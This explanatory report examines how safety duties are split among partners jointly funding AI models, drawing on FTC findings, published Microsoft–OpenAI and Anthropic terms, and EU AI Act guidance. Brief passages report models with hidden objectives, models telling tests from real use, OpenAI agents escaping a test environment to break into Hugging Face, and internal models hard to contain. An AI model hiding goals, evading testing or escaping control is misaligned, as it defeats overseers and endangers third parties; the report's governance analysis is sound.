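# Safety obligations in jointly funded AI models when partners have unequal access

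## Who pays for a shared model and who can inspect it

A jointly funded AI model is one to which two or more organisations contribute money, computing time, data or staff. Training the model produces a large set of numbers, the *weights*, which determine how it responds to what a user types. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Usually one partner, sometimes two, has a copy and may inspect the model, while the others cannot examine what they helped fund. Safety obligations are the contractual and legal duties to look for dangers in the model, report them, act on them and compensate people the model harms. These duties are hard to allocate because the partner best placed to notice a danger may have contributed only a small share of the money.

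A *weight holder* is a partner that has the weights and may inspect or change them. A *partner without access* contributes money, computing power, data or staff but cannot inspect the weights, the training data or both.

Organisations share the work mainly because it is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. In April 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, put it at close to $1 billion for the models of that time and predicted $5 billion to $10 billion for 2025 and 2026. His remark appears in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a study by US Federal Trade Commission staff.

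### What each stage shows about risk

Developers build a model in stages, and different organisations sometimes carry out different stages. Knowledge of the risks is therefore scattered from the beginning.

Developers and their contractors start by gathering text, images and other material from across the internet, then clean and filter it. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), which FTC staff calculate is roughly 112 million novels. Nobody can read that much, so safety at this stage depends on automatic filters that remove dangerous knowledge. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades what a developer might disclose about these filters. The lowest level is a list of excluded topics, and a partner that has only this list cannot check how well the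 filters worked. A fuller disclosure estimates how much dual-use material, which has both harmless and harmful uses, got past the filters. The fullest lets an outsider run controlled searches on the data itself.

Next, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data for weeks or months, and the training software adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Staff then refine the model on narrower data and reward the kinds of answer that people prefer. The finished weights contain everything the model can do, including things it normally declines to do. Someone with the weights can watch the internal computations while the model answers, or retrain it slightly to see whether a hidden ability surfaces. This is called *white-box testing*, whereas *black-box testing* uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

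A tester's level of access can determine what the tester finds. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to an interface did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result does not show how much the weights alone helped. The paper's own experiments suggest that the value of seeing a model's internals depends on the danger being tested for. Extra queries and computing helped more than a view of the internals in estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. But the internals were decisive in catching a developer who passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Both tests used small models that the researchers had trained for the purpose, so the pattern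 is only a hint about billion-dollar models.

Developers alternate this refining with tests until the results meet their specification, so they have test results well before anyone else sees the model. A complete set includes methods, thresholds and transcripts of staff trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Outsiders often get much less. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once gave the independent evaluator METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. An attestation is useful, but by itself it does not show how thoroughly the company tested. Even complete results have limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

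Before release, the developer adds other components to the model, such as filters that block harmful requests, standing instructions (the *system prompt*) and tools like a web browser. Users interact only with the combined system. If it refuses a dangerous request, a tester who cannot see the system prompt may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the ability or has it and is following an instruction. The difference matters if someone later changes the instruction, because a model that has the ability might then comply.

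Once the model is in operation, the usage logs, which store prompts and answers, are the best evidence of what people do with it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a developer's internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may never arise in controlled tests.

The developer may not hold the logs either. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through a service called Bedrock. In June 2026 AWS's *Data retention*, a page of customer documentation, stated that prompts and answers for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, went to Anthropic and were retained for up to 30 days. The October version states that for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, AWS keeps the prompts and answers for up to 30 days and does not send them to Anthropic.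 AWS may have people review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. A clause written in June that required "the developer" to monitor use would have named the wrong company by October, because AWS then held the main evidence of misuse for these models.

### Five kinds of access

When an agreement promises a partner "access", the word may refer to a copy of the weights, hosting, use through an interface, training data, or internal reports. A partner can have one of these without the others.

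A copy of the weights is the most powerful form of access. Its holder can test the model at will and change it without technical help from anyone. But the copy does not include the training data. Even when a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, it may keep the data private. FTC staff describe openness as a spectrum on which published weights are the minimum and published data is a possible addition.

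*Hosting* means running a model on one's own computers. The host's machines store the weight files, but the host may have no right or no practical means to open them. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* covers a version of Google's Gemini model that runs on a customer's premises. It points to Confidential VMs, virtual machines that keep their memory encrypted while a program runs, as a way to protect weights in use. This kind of protection can prevent the customer from reading the weights even when the server is in the customer's own building.

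A host does have a record of activity. Cloud companies keep technical data for billing and for managing their machines, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that they could probably use it to distinguish the training of a large model from its use by many customers, and to measure the computing involved. This data doesn't show whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The host can also cut off the computing, so it may be able to stop a model even though it cannot judge the model's dangers.

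Testers who can use a model only through an interface, either a chat window or a connection for other software (an *API*), can do little more than black-box testing. They can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour).

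A partner with access to the training data can predict what the model may have learned, but cannot check those predictions without access to the model. Partners in a shared project often see only part of the data, as when a hospital knows the patient records it contributed but nothing about the other sources.

Internal reports include test results, records of incidents and descriptions of the safeguards. A company can easily share or withhold them, and outsiders may receive few of them even after a serious incident. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They could not prompt the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public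 from their report.

### What the money buys

Paying for a model gives a funder none of these five things unless an agreement or a law adds them. Funders often bargain for something else, as the cloud investments show. By the time of the FTC study, Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic. In return, the cloud companies got equity or claims on profit, a share of revenue, and customers. Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, so a good part of the investment came back as payment for computing. According to press reports, neither Amazon's nor Google's shares in Anthropic carry votes.

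Some investors of this size have negotiated access to a developer's core technology. The FTC staff found that the cloud company had such access in more than one of the three partnerships, in certain cases with a right to test or sell the technology. These terms were negotiated separately and differed from one partnership to the next. The study was about competition, and the FTC staff anonymised or blacked out much of the detail, so a reader often cannot tell which company obtained what. Smaller funders can expect less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts investors and insurers among the outsiders who bear the risks of AI systems but have little ability to scrutinise them. Developers that open their records to outside assessors typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

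Shared models come from three main arrangements. In one, a cloud company supplies money and computing to an AI lab that keeps control of development. The FTC counted more than $20 billion in cumulative investment across three such partnerships, the oldest of which, between Microsoft and OpenAI, dates from 2019.

In a research consortium, universities, institutes, companies and computing centres sign a common agreement, and one member, the *coordinator*, manages the project and deals with the funder. Much of what members contribute is staff and machine time. Every member may hold the weights, or only whoever ran the training.

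In the remaining arrangement, a ministry or agency provides money, public data or time on a state computer, and a company builds the model. The agency may also be one of the model's main users, and another part of the same government may regulate the model. This gives the state sources of information and pressure that a private funder lacks, though the official who signed the contract may not have access to them.

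### Three questions and an invented example

Anyone drafting or judging such an arrangement has to establish how each partner learns of a risk, what it can stop, and what it pays if harm follows.

A partner's right to be told of dangers and its right to block a release depend on each other. The right to block is of little use to a partner that learns of a danger only after the release. A partner that is told of a danger but has no power to stop it may even be worse off than one that never knew, if a court later asks what it did with the knowledge.

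Suppose four partners build a model that costs $1 billion. The developer pays $200 million and holds the weights and the data. A cloud company contributes $600 million, mostly as computing, and hosts the model but may not inspect it. A public agency pays $150 million and can use the model only through an interface. A data partner supplies data valued at $50 million and sees neither the weights nor anyone else's data.

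| Partner (invented) | Copy of the weights | Hosting | Use through an interface | Training data | Internal reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, $200 million | Yes, and may change them | No | Yes | All of it | Writes them |
| Cloud company, $600 million | No: the files are on its machines, but it may not open them | Yes | Only if the contract adds it | No | Only if the contract adds them |
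| Public agency, $150 million | No | No | Yes | No | Only if the contract adds them |
| Data partner, $50 million | No | No | Only if the contract adds it | Its own only | Only if the contract adds them |

The three partners without access have supplied $800 million of the $1 billion. Suppose that a week before release the developer's staff find that the model can guide a novice through an attack on a water utility. The cloud company sees only that its chips are in use, and the data partner hears nothing. The agency tries a few alarming prompts and is reassured when the filters block them.

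The developer can stop the release by withholding the model. The cloud company could switch off the servers, but it risks a claim for breach unless its contract allows this. The agency can stop using the model, but that doesn't stop other users. The data partner can ask for its data back, but that won't change the weights because training is over.

A month after release, the positions may be reversed. The cloud company's reviewers may be the first to see someone planning the attack if the company holds the logs, as Amazon came to do on its service. The developer then needs an *information right*, a contractual or legal right to be told specified things by a specified time.

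If the attack succeeds, the partners would not necessarily owe damages in the proportions 60, 20, 15 and 5. They could agree among themselves to use those proportions, or to cap each partner's share at the amount it contributed. Either agreement would depend on how the contributions are valued, and the values of two of the four are partly or wholly matters of opinion. FTC staff saw documents in which cloud companies gave their AI partners discounts well beyond some of those they advertised, so "$600 million of computing" could be a list price or a discounted one. The $50 million value of the data is simply the figure the partners agreed on when they signed. A generous valuation that increased the data partner's share of the profits would also increase its share of the damages.

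## What cloud companies and AI labs have agreed

The cloud company in the invented example contributed $600 million but could not open the files on its own machines. Real cloud companies have bargained for more access, including engineers inside the lab and early notice of big decisions. But they bargained as investors, suppliers and sometimes rivals, so the known terms mostly deal with money and technology. Some of those terms could also help a partner learn of a danger. To tell which, a reader has to check what the developer must hand over, what triggers the handover and what the partner may do with it.

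### How the FTC got the terms

Companies rarely publish these contracts, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from the FTC study. In January 2024 the agency ordered five companies (Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet) to hand over their partnership agreements and side letters, and to explain how they influenced their partners, including their decisions about launching products. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in January 2025.

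The order covered whole agreements, so staff probably saw any safety clauses in them. But this was a competition study, and none of the order's five groups of questions were about safety. Staff had no particular reason to report a clause requiring a lab to warn its cloud partner about a dangerous model, so the absence of such a clause from the study is weak evidence that none existed.

The study is also hard to apply to any one contract. Staff often write that "at least one" partnership contained a term, which could mean one, two or all three. If at least one partnership provided advance notice and at least one exchanged engineers, these could be different partnerships. A drafter can treat the findings as a list of terms that some large company has obtained, but cannot assume that any company obtained them all.

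Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, called the evidence "snapshots" and dissented from the staff's section on the partnerships' possible effects. She also suggested studying later whether agreements between these companies contain design requirements that change what consumers see. Her concern was censorship, but a requirement to include a safety filter would be the same kind of term, and the study leaves open whether any contract has one.

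### Which rights would carry a safety warning

At least one partnership allowed the cloud company's executives to advise the developer, and at least one promised the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. That notice might not cover safety findings. In the invented example, the developer's staff discovered a week before release that the model could guide an attack on a water utility. If the developer released it on schedule, it might say that it had made no new decision and owed nobody notice. To provide warning in such cases, the clause would have to require notice of findings as well as decisions. FTC staff add that the cloud companies used these rights to varying extents, so even a well-drafted right may go unused.

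Microsoft had a more direct source of information until July 2024, when it gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board while competition authorities were examining the partnership. An observer can typically attend board meetings without voting, and so hears what the board hears, including bad news that nobody has thought to put in a report for investors. When Microsoft gave up the seat, a company spokesperson said that it would continue to receive information and that regular stakeholder meetings would "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". Safety is therefore a stated topic of those meetings, but a press statement doesn't establish what OpenAI has to disclose at them.

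One person sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft for more than three years. Directors normally owe confidentiality to each company they serve, so a shared director who learned of a danger at OpenAI could not simply have told Microsoft.

The reporting duty that staff describe most firmly is commercial. At least one contract explicitly required the partners to exchange financial and performance information. One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends, and at least one saw its partner's customer counts. A safety problem would show up in these figures only after it had driven customers away.

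Employee exchanges are a promising way for a cloud company to learn about safety problems in its partner's models. At least one partnership let employees join the other company's teams, spend most of their time there and develop products with them. One respondent called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology. An engineer who works beside the people testing a model may hear about an alarming result before anyone writes it down. Confidentiality terms that are not public determine whether the engineer may tell the home company. The developer has a reason to make those terms strict, because all three cloud companies build competing models, and an internal document at one respondent described the risk of cloud partners "cloning" their partners' research. The partners could exempt safety findings from the confidentiality clause and name the people who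 may receive them.

Of these rights, only access to the model technology itself would let a partner find a danger without waiting to be told about it. According to the documents, the cloud companies would get direct access to the specifications of advanced models, to development methods and to the processes for testing and deploying them. Knowing how a lab tests its models is useful, but it is not the same as having the results. Microsoft appears to have the most extensive access. In November 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". A company with such rights could run its own safety tests if the licence allows that use, but the access came about for commercial reasons. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive.

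The remaining term concerns launch dates. One cloud company listed as its "core ask" that models and updates reach its platform at the same time as they reach others. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model through its own interface before launching it on the partner's cloud. This sales clause also affects safety. The cloud company must receive the model before launch to install it, so it has a short period in which it could test the model. If the clause covers updates, customers on the partner's cloud also get safety fixes without delay.

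However, a developer that first tried a risky model on a few outside users might breach such a clause, depending on whether a limited trial counts as a release. And if the cloud company refused to install a model it considered unsafe, the developer might be unable to release it anywhere, and a clause about sales would work as a veto. More likely, the two companies would argue about who was in breach. An agreement that ties launches together should provide for a refusal on safety grounds.

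### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI have the oldest of the partnerships, and its terms can be traced furthest because the two companies have repeatedly announced changes. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI wrote that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's commercial rights would therefore end at about the point where the technology became most powerful.

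The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft could pass for a safety measure because it would keep the most capable systems out of an ordinary commercial licence. But the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is too loose to settle a dispute about money. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) relays a press report that a 2023 agreement instead set a financial test, under which OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A system can be dangerous while earning far less, so this test cannot serve as a danger threshold. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025).

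The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025 and amended it in April 2026. The table compares OpenAI's two announcements (OpenAI, 2025; OpenAI, 2026). Azure is Microsoft's cloud, and IP stands for intellectual property.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | IP rights through 2032, including models after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" | Non-exclusive licence through 2032; guardrails not mentioned |
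| Research methods and internal-only models | Rights until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Deciding that AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Revenue share | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |
| Launches | Microsoft's cloud has exclusive rights to OpenAI's API until AGI | Products ship first on Azure, with an exception; OpenAI may sell on any cloud |

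The list of changed terms mentions safety only in the phrase "safety guardrails," which could have two meanings. The phrase may oblige Microsoft, which receives the technology, to put safeguards around any post-AGI model it uses, or it may allow OpenAI, which holds the weights, to withhold or restrict such a model until OpenAI is satisfied with the safeguards. The announcement does not specify who decides which guardrails are appropriate.

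The same document sets a much more precise limit. If Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to build AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to computing caps. Computing can be measured, so the partners could at least tell whether Microsoft had exceeded the caps. The caps were far above what developers were then using to train leading models, so they probably restrained nobody. They may have been meant to protect OpenAI from a competitor rather than to protect the public.

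The expert panel deserves more attention from drafters. The two partners had strong financial interests in opposite answers to a question about what a model could do, and they agreed to let outsiders check the answer. Partners who disagree about whether a model is safe could also use an outside panel, but it would need broader terms. The existing panel acts only after OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and it considers whether the system is AGI, not whether it is dangerous. The announcement includes no list of members, selection method, deadline or right to examine the weights. A safety panel would need all of these, along with a rule on whether the release waits for its answer.

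In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. The terms published two months later included neither. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause was that OpenAI wanted to sell its products on Amazon's cloud and Microsoft was concerned that this might violate its contract. The Decoder and Willison both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. That is the natural reading for the payments, and probably for the licence to models and products, which now has a fixed end date. However, the panel's verdict may still be able to end Microsoft's rights to research, as it could under the 2025 terms, because the April announcement contains nothing about those rights.

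Microsoft and OpenAI published the April terms in the same words, so they presumably agreed on the wording. OpenAI has to launch its products on Azure before any other cloud, except where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" provide the capabilities they need. Read literally, the exception applies only if both conditions hold, so if Microsoft could run a model but refused because it thought the model unsafe, OpenAI might have to wait. It seems unlikely that the companies meant the word "and" to give Microsoft a safety veto, and the full contract may settle the point. Neither announcement mentions the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to review releases.

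### Models that never leave the lab

The October 2025 terms are unusual in addressing internal models. They define research as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems" and give "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example. They add that "beyond that" research does not include model weights, architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning a model. Microsoft keeps its rights to these.

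With rights to the weights and the fine-tuning code, Microsoft is much closer to being a weight holder than an ordinary host is, at least for the models the licence covers. Its rights in a model that OpenAI keeps to itself are less clear.

Suppose that in 2027 OpenAI trains a model solely to write software for its own use. If "beyond that" means "apart from internal models", the whole model counts as research, including its weights, and Microsoft's rights to it end in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI. But the definition refers to methods, and weights are not a method. On that reading, only the know-how behind the model is research, and Microsoft's rights to the weights last through 2032. The first reading fits the wording better.

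Oddly, if the internal model itself turned out to be AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to it as soon as the outside panel confirmed this. Microsoft would have kept those rights, with guardrails, if OpenAI had released the same model as a product.

Either reading leaves a more basic gap, because the published terms do not oblige OpenAI to tell Microsoft that an internal model exists, let alone how it behaved in testing. A right to IP is normally a permission to use it. The word "intended" is also open to dispute, since OpenAI presumably decides what it intends and may change its mind after training. A lab could describe a model as internal for a year, use it every day for important work, and then sell it.

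The April 2026 terms are even less clear, and only someone with the contract can say what they cover. They give Microsoft a licence to IP for "models and products", which might include internal models. But the companies had put internal models in a separate category six months earlier, which suggests that the licence might not cover them. The companies call the new agreement an amendment, so terms they did not mention may continue, in which case the 2025 rules still apply to research.

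This drafting problem matters because internal models may be more than rough drafts of public ones. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A cloud partner may be exposed to such a model without selling it, because an escape could begin on the partner's computers if the lab runs the model there.

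Microsoft has a lot at stake financially, too. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, citing Microsoft's quarterly filing, that OpenAI generated $10 billion of the company's revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of the total. Plaintiffs have also begun to sue Microsoft alongside OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. A partner in this position would do better with a clause that requires the lab to disclose the existence and test results of any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing, whatever the model's intended use.

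### What Amazon and Google have in Anthropic

The FTC study had to rely on press reports for the claim that Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Better evidence is now available in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator on October 26 as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. The filing describes Class N stock, which is held mainly by "strategic business partners" and has no voting rights except where the law requires them. The shares generally gain votes only when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

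Even with ordinary votes, a cloud company would have little control over Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. On other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, a company owned by Anthropic's founders will have 50.1% of the votes after the sale. An investor who believes the board is ignoring a danger can therefore object but cannot replace the directors.

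Amazon has since invested far more without changing this. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), Amazon's total investment rose from the $8 billion in the FTC study to $18 billion by the end of June 2026, after it bought $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock that spring. Another $15 billion remained available under a financing agreement. Google may buy up to $10 billion of Class N stock when Anthropic goes public.

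Anthropic published several of the financing contracts with its filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the 33 exhibits and found that Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. The revenue targets are blacked out.

Funding that depends on revenue can affect safety even if the contract never mentions safety. Suppose that Anthropic finds a serious fault in a model and wants to delay it for three months. If the lost sales cause it to miss a revenue target, it may also lose money it was counting on to pay for computing. The partner would then be penalising the developer for caution, perhaps without knowing about the fault. Drafters can prevent this by extending the deadline for the target whenever the developer delays or withdraws a model for a documented safety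 reason, though the partners would need a way to stop the developer from using safety as an excuse for poor sales.

Amazon's and Google's practical power over Anthropic comes from distributing its models. EconoTimes reported that sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. That is almost $8 billion of roughly $16.3 billion. If a large cloud company stopped offering a model, it would hurt Anthropic badly, but it would also lose its own income from those sales and might be in breach of contract. Anthropic also has to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, so neither company can easily end the relationship.

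A partner can also raise concerns with government. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among technology leaders who told senior US officials of security risks in Anthropic's newest models, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). *Amazon CEO reportedly raised Anthropic model concerns before government crackdown* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon researchers had used one of the models, Claude Fable 5, to obtain information that could help in cyberattacks.

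That same week, the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut down both models worldwide, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). The timing suggests that Amazon's warning contributed to the order, but the reports do not prove it.

If the accounts are right, Amazon's researchers found the problem by using the model, which they could have done without any special right as an investor. Going to the government may have stopped the model everywhere at once, which no published term allows Amazon to do. Small funders cannot count on that route, since few can get a meeting with the US Treasury secretary. The remedy is also crude, because every customer lost the models, including those who had nothing to do with cyberattacks.

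### What is still secret

Microsoft and OpenAI have published summaries of their 2025 and 2026 terms, each about a page long, but not the full agreements. The unpublished text presumably defines the guardrails and research rights, and it might include unannounced duties to report dangers.

Some of Anthropic's actual contracts are public, but with gaps. US rules allow a company to black out information that it treats as confidential and is not material to investors. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out chip prices, computing capacity, conversion prices and the revenue targets. A bigger gap is that the list of exhibits includes no contract under which Amazon or Google provides cloud services to Anthropic or sells its models. One would expect those contracts to specify who monitors use, who reports an incident and who may take a model down.

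The FTC's order required the companies to submit their full agreements, but the confidentiality rules for such studies limit what the agency can publish. Its documents also end in September 2024, before the Microsoft and OpenAI terms changed twice and before Amazon's latest investments. A ministry or university drafting its own agreement will therefore find little safety language to borrow from the industry's largest deals beyond "appropriate safety guardrails".

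## Which partner the law holds responsible for safety

Partners may have safety duties even if their contract doesn't mention safety, because the EU and three American states impose duties directly on organisations behind large AI models. EU law places these duties mainly on whoever launches a model under its own name, while California, New York and Illinois place them on whoever trains it. A partner may therefore have no duties under these laws even if it supplied most of the money, and a partner without access to the weights may still have to carry out a full set of safety tests.

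Partners can work out who owes what in five steps:

1. Estimate the computing used in training, because each law applies only above a certain amount.
2. For the EU, establish who first supplies the model there and whose name it carries.
3. For the three states, establish who trained the model or initiated the training, and whether that organisation and its affiliates earn more than $500 million a year.
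4. Check whether any partner has since retrained the model for its own purposes.
5. List each responsible organisation's duties and mark those it cannot perform with the access it has.

To apply these steps to the four partners in the invented example, suppose that training took 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The developer earned $300 million last year and the cloud company $80 billion. Customers can use the model in the EU and in all three states.

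### Who is the provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model. Under the Act's definition, quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider develops a model or has it developed, and also places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Companies and public authorities can both be providers, wherever they are based. Placing a model on the market means being the first to supply it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, for example through an online interface or as a download.

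The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If the training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a *systemic risk*, meaning that its advanced capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The model in the example took 30 times that many. Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026.

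The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so their examples are the best available guide to how it would treat a joint project. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises several of these examples.

If one organisation builds a model for another and the customer launches it, the customer is the provider. In the example, if the public agency commissioned the model from the developer and launched it as its own, the agency would owe the safety duties even though it can use the model only through an interface. The agency might argue that a free public service is not a commercial activity, but the fact that it is free would not settle the matter.

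A repository's owner does not become a model's provider when someone else uploads the model there. The same is probably true of a cloud company that sells the developer's model under the developer's name. But if the cloud company launched the model first under its own brand, its $600 million could look like payment for having a model developed, and it might be the provider.

The Commission's position is that when a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator, or else the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. But a coordinator may do little more than organise meetings and pass on funds, while another member trains the model and launches it under its own name. That member fits the Act's definition of a provider better. The coordinator's usual role as provider is therefore best read as a starting point, which the partners can strengthen or displace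 by deciding who will launch the model and under what name. A clause that merely calls the developer "the provider" is unlikely to displace it if the coordinator's name is on the product.

Making the consortium the provider raises a practical problem because many consortia are only contracts between their members, with no staff or bank account of their own. Members who choose this route need to name an organisation to answer the Commission's letters and give it the money and information to do so.

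A partner can also become the provider unintentionally. Suppose the developer is based outside the EU and explicitly excludes use of its model there, but the data partner builds the model into a product for European hospitals. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the company that brings such a product to the EU becomes the provider of the underlying model. The data partner would then have safety duties for a model whose weights it has never seen. A partner should therefore check the licence for territorial limits before building on a shared model.

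A company that builds a product on a model is normally responsible only for the product. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the example of a company that sells a customer-facing chatbot under its own brand. As the provider of an *AI system*, the company has separate duties, but it does not take on the model provider's duties if it makes only modest changes to the underlying model.

### What a coordinator without the weights can do

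Suppose the four partners form a consortium and make the agency its coordinator. If the agency is also the provider, it can perform some of its duties without access to the weights. For example, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10²⁵ operations, and it may learn this before training begins. The notice must include an estimate of the computation and an explanation of the method. The developer and the cloud company can supply both without showing the agency anything about the model's behaviour.

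Other duties require more access than the agency has. The agency must publish a summary of the training content, but the developer holds the data. The agency must have the model tested, including by people who try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but it could do only some of this testing through its interface. It must also protect machines in the cloud company's buildings.

The simplest solution is for the developer to launch the model under its own name. This should move the provider's duties to the partner that can perform most of them, though the agency loses the prestige of having its name on the model. The partners have to settle this before the launch, because rebranding the model later does not undo its first supply.

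If the agency wants to remain the provider, it can pay the developer and the cloud company to do the work on its behalf. The European Commission treats development done on a provider's behalf as part of the same model's lifecycle, from the main training run onwards. The agency is therefore still responsible for a risky change the developer makes for it a year after launch. Its contract should require the developer to announce such changes in advance and hand over the test results, and the cloud company to provide evidence of its security.

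The agency can also refuse to launch until it has the evidence. It has the most bargaining power at this point, unless the contract requires it to launch on a fixed date or lets the developer launch alone.

### When a partner modifies the model

A partner with a copy of the weights may retrain the model for its own customers. Under the guidelines, the partner becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing that went into the original model. In the example, the threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Computing made up most of the cloud company's $600 million contribution, so a modification of that size would cost somewhat less than $200 million at the same prices.

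Few partners will spend that much. If a partner does, and the original model posed a systemic risk, the partner takes on all the systemic-risk duties. For a less powerful model, the partner only has to document its own changes and the data it added, and apply a copyright policy to them.

The overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives fixed thresholds of one-third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and one-third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. These make sense as a fallback for a modifier that cannot find out how much computing was used to train the original model. On that reading, a partner that did not know the original figure in the example would become a provider at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one-thirtieth of the threshold for a partner that did. Anyone who receives weights should therefore ask for the training total in writing.

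The amount of computing used to change a model is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog from the law firm DLA Piper, reports cases in which fine-tuning on a dataset that was not particularly large quickly and materially changed what a model could do. A partner might remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests for a tiny fraction of $200 million. That partner would stay far below the threshold, and the original provider may not know about the change. The partners can close this gap by requiring anyone who alters the safeguards to test the altered model and tell the others, however little computing the change took.

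### Open models and research

A provider that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from preparing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. If the provider is outside the EU, it can also be exempt from appointing a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so it would not help the partners in the example. For a smaller model, partners without access gain the weights, because publishing them is a condition of the exemption, but they lose a legal claim to documents that might explain how the developer made the model. The exemption also does not apply if the provider makes money from the model, and the artificialintelligenceact.eu overview lists fees for hosted access as one sign of this. A consortium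 that planned to recover its computing costs through such fees would need to check whether it still qualifies.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that an organisation uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A consortium can therefore train and study a model without its members becoming providers, as long as nobody places it on the market.

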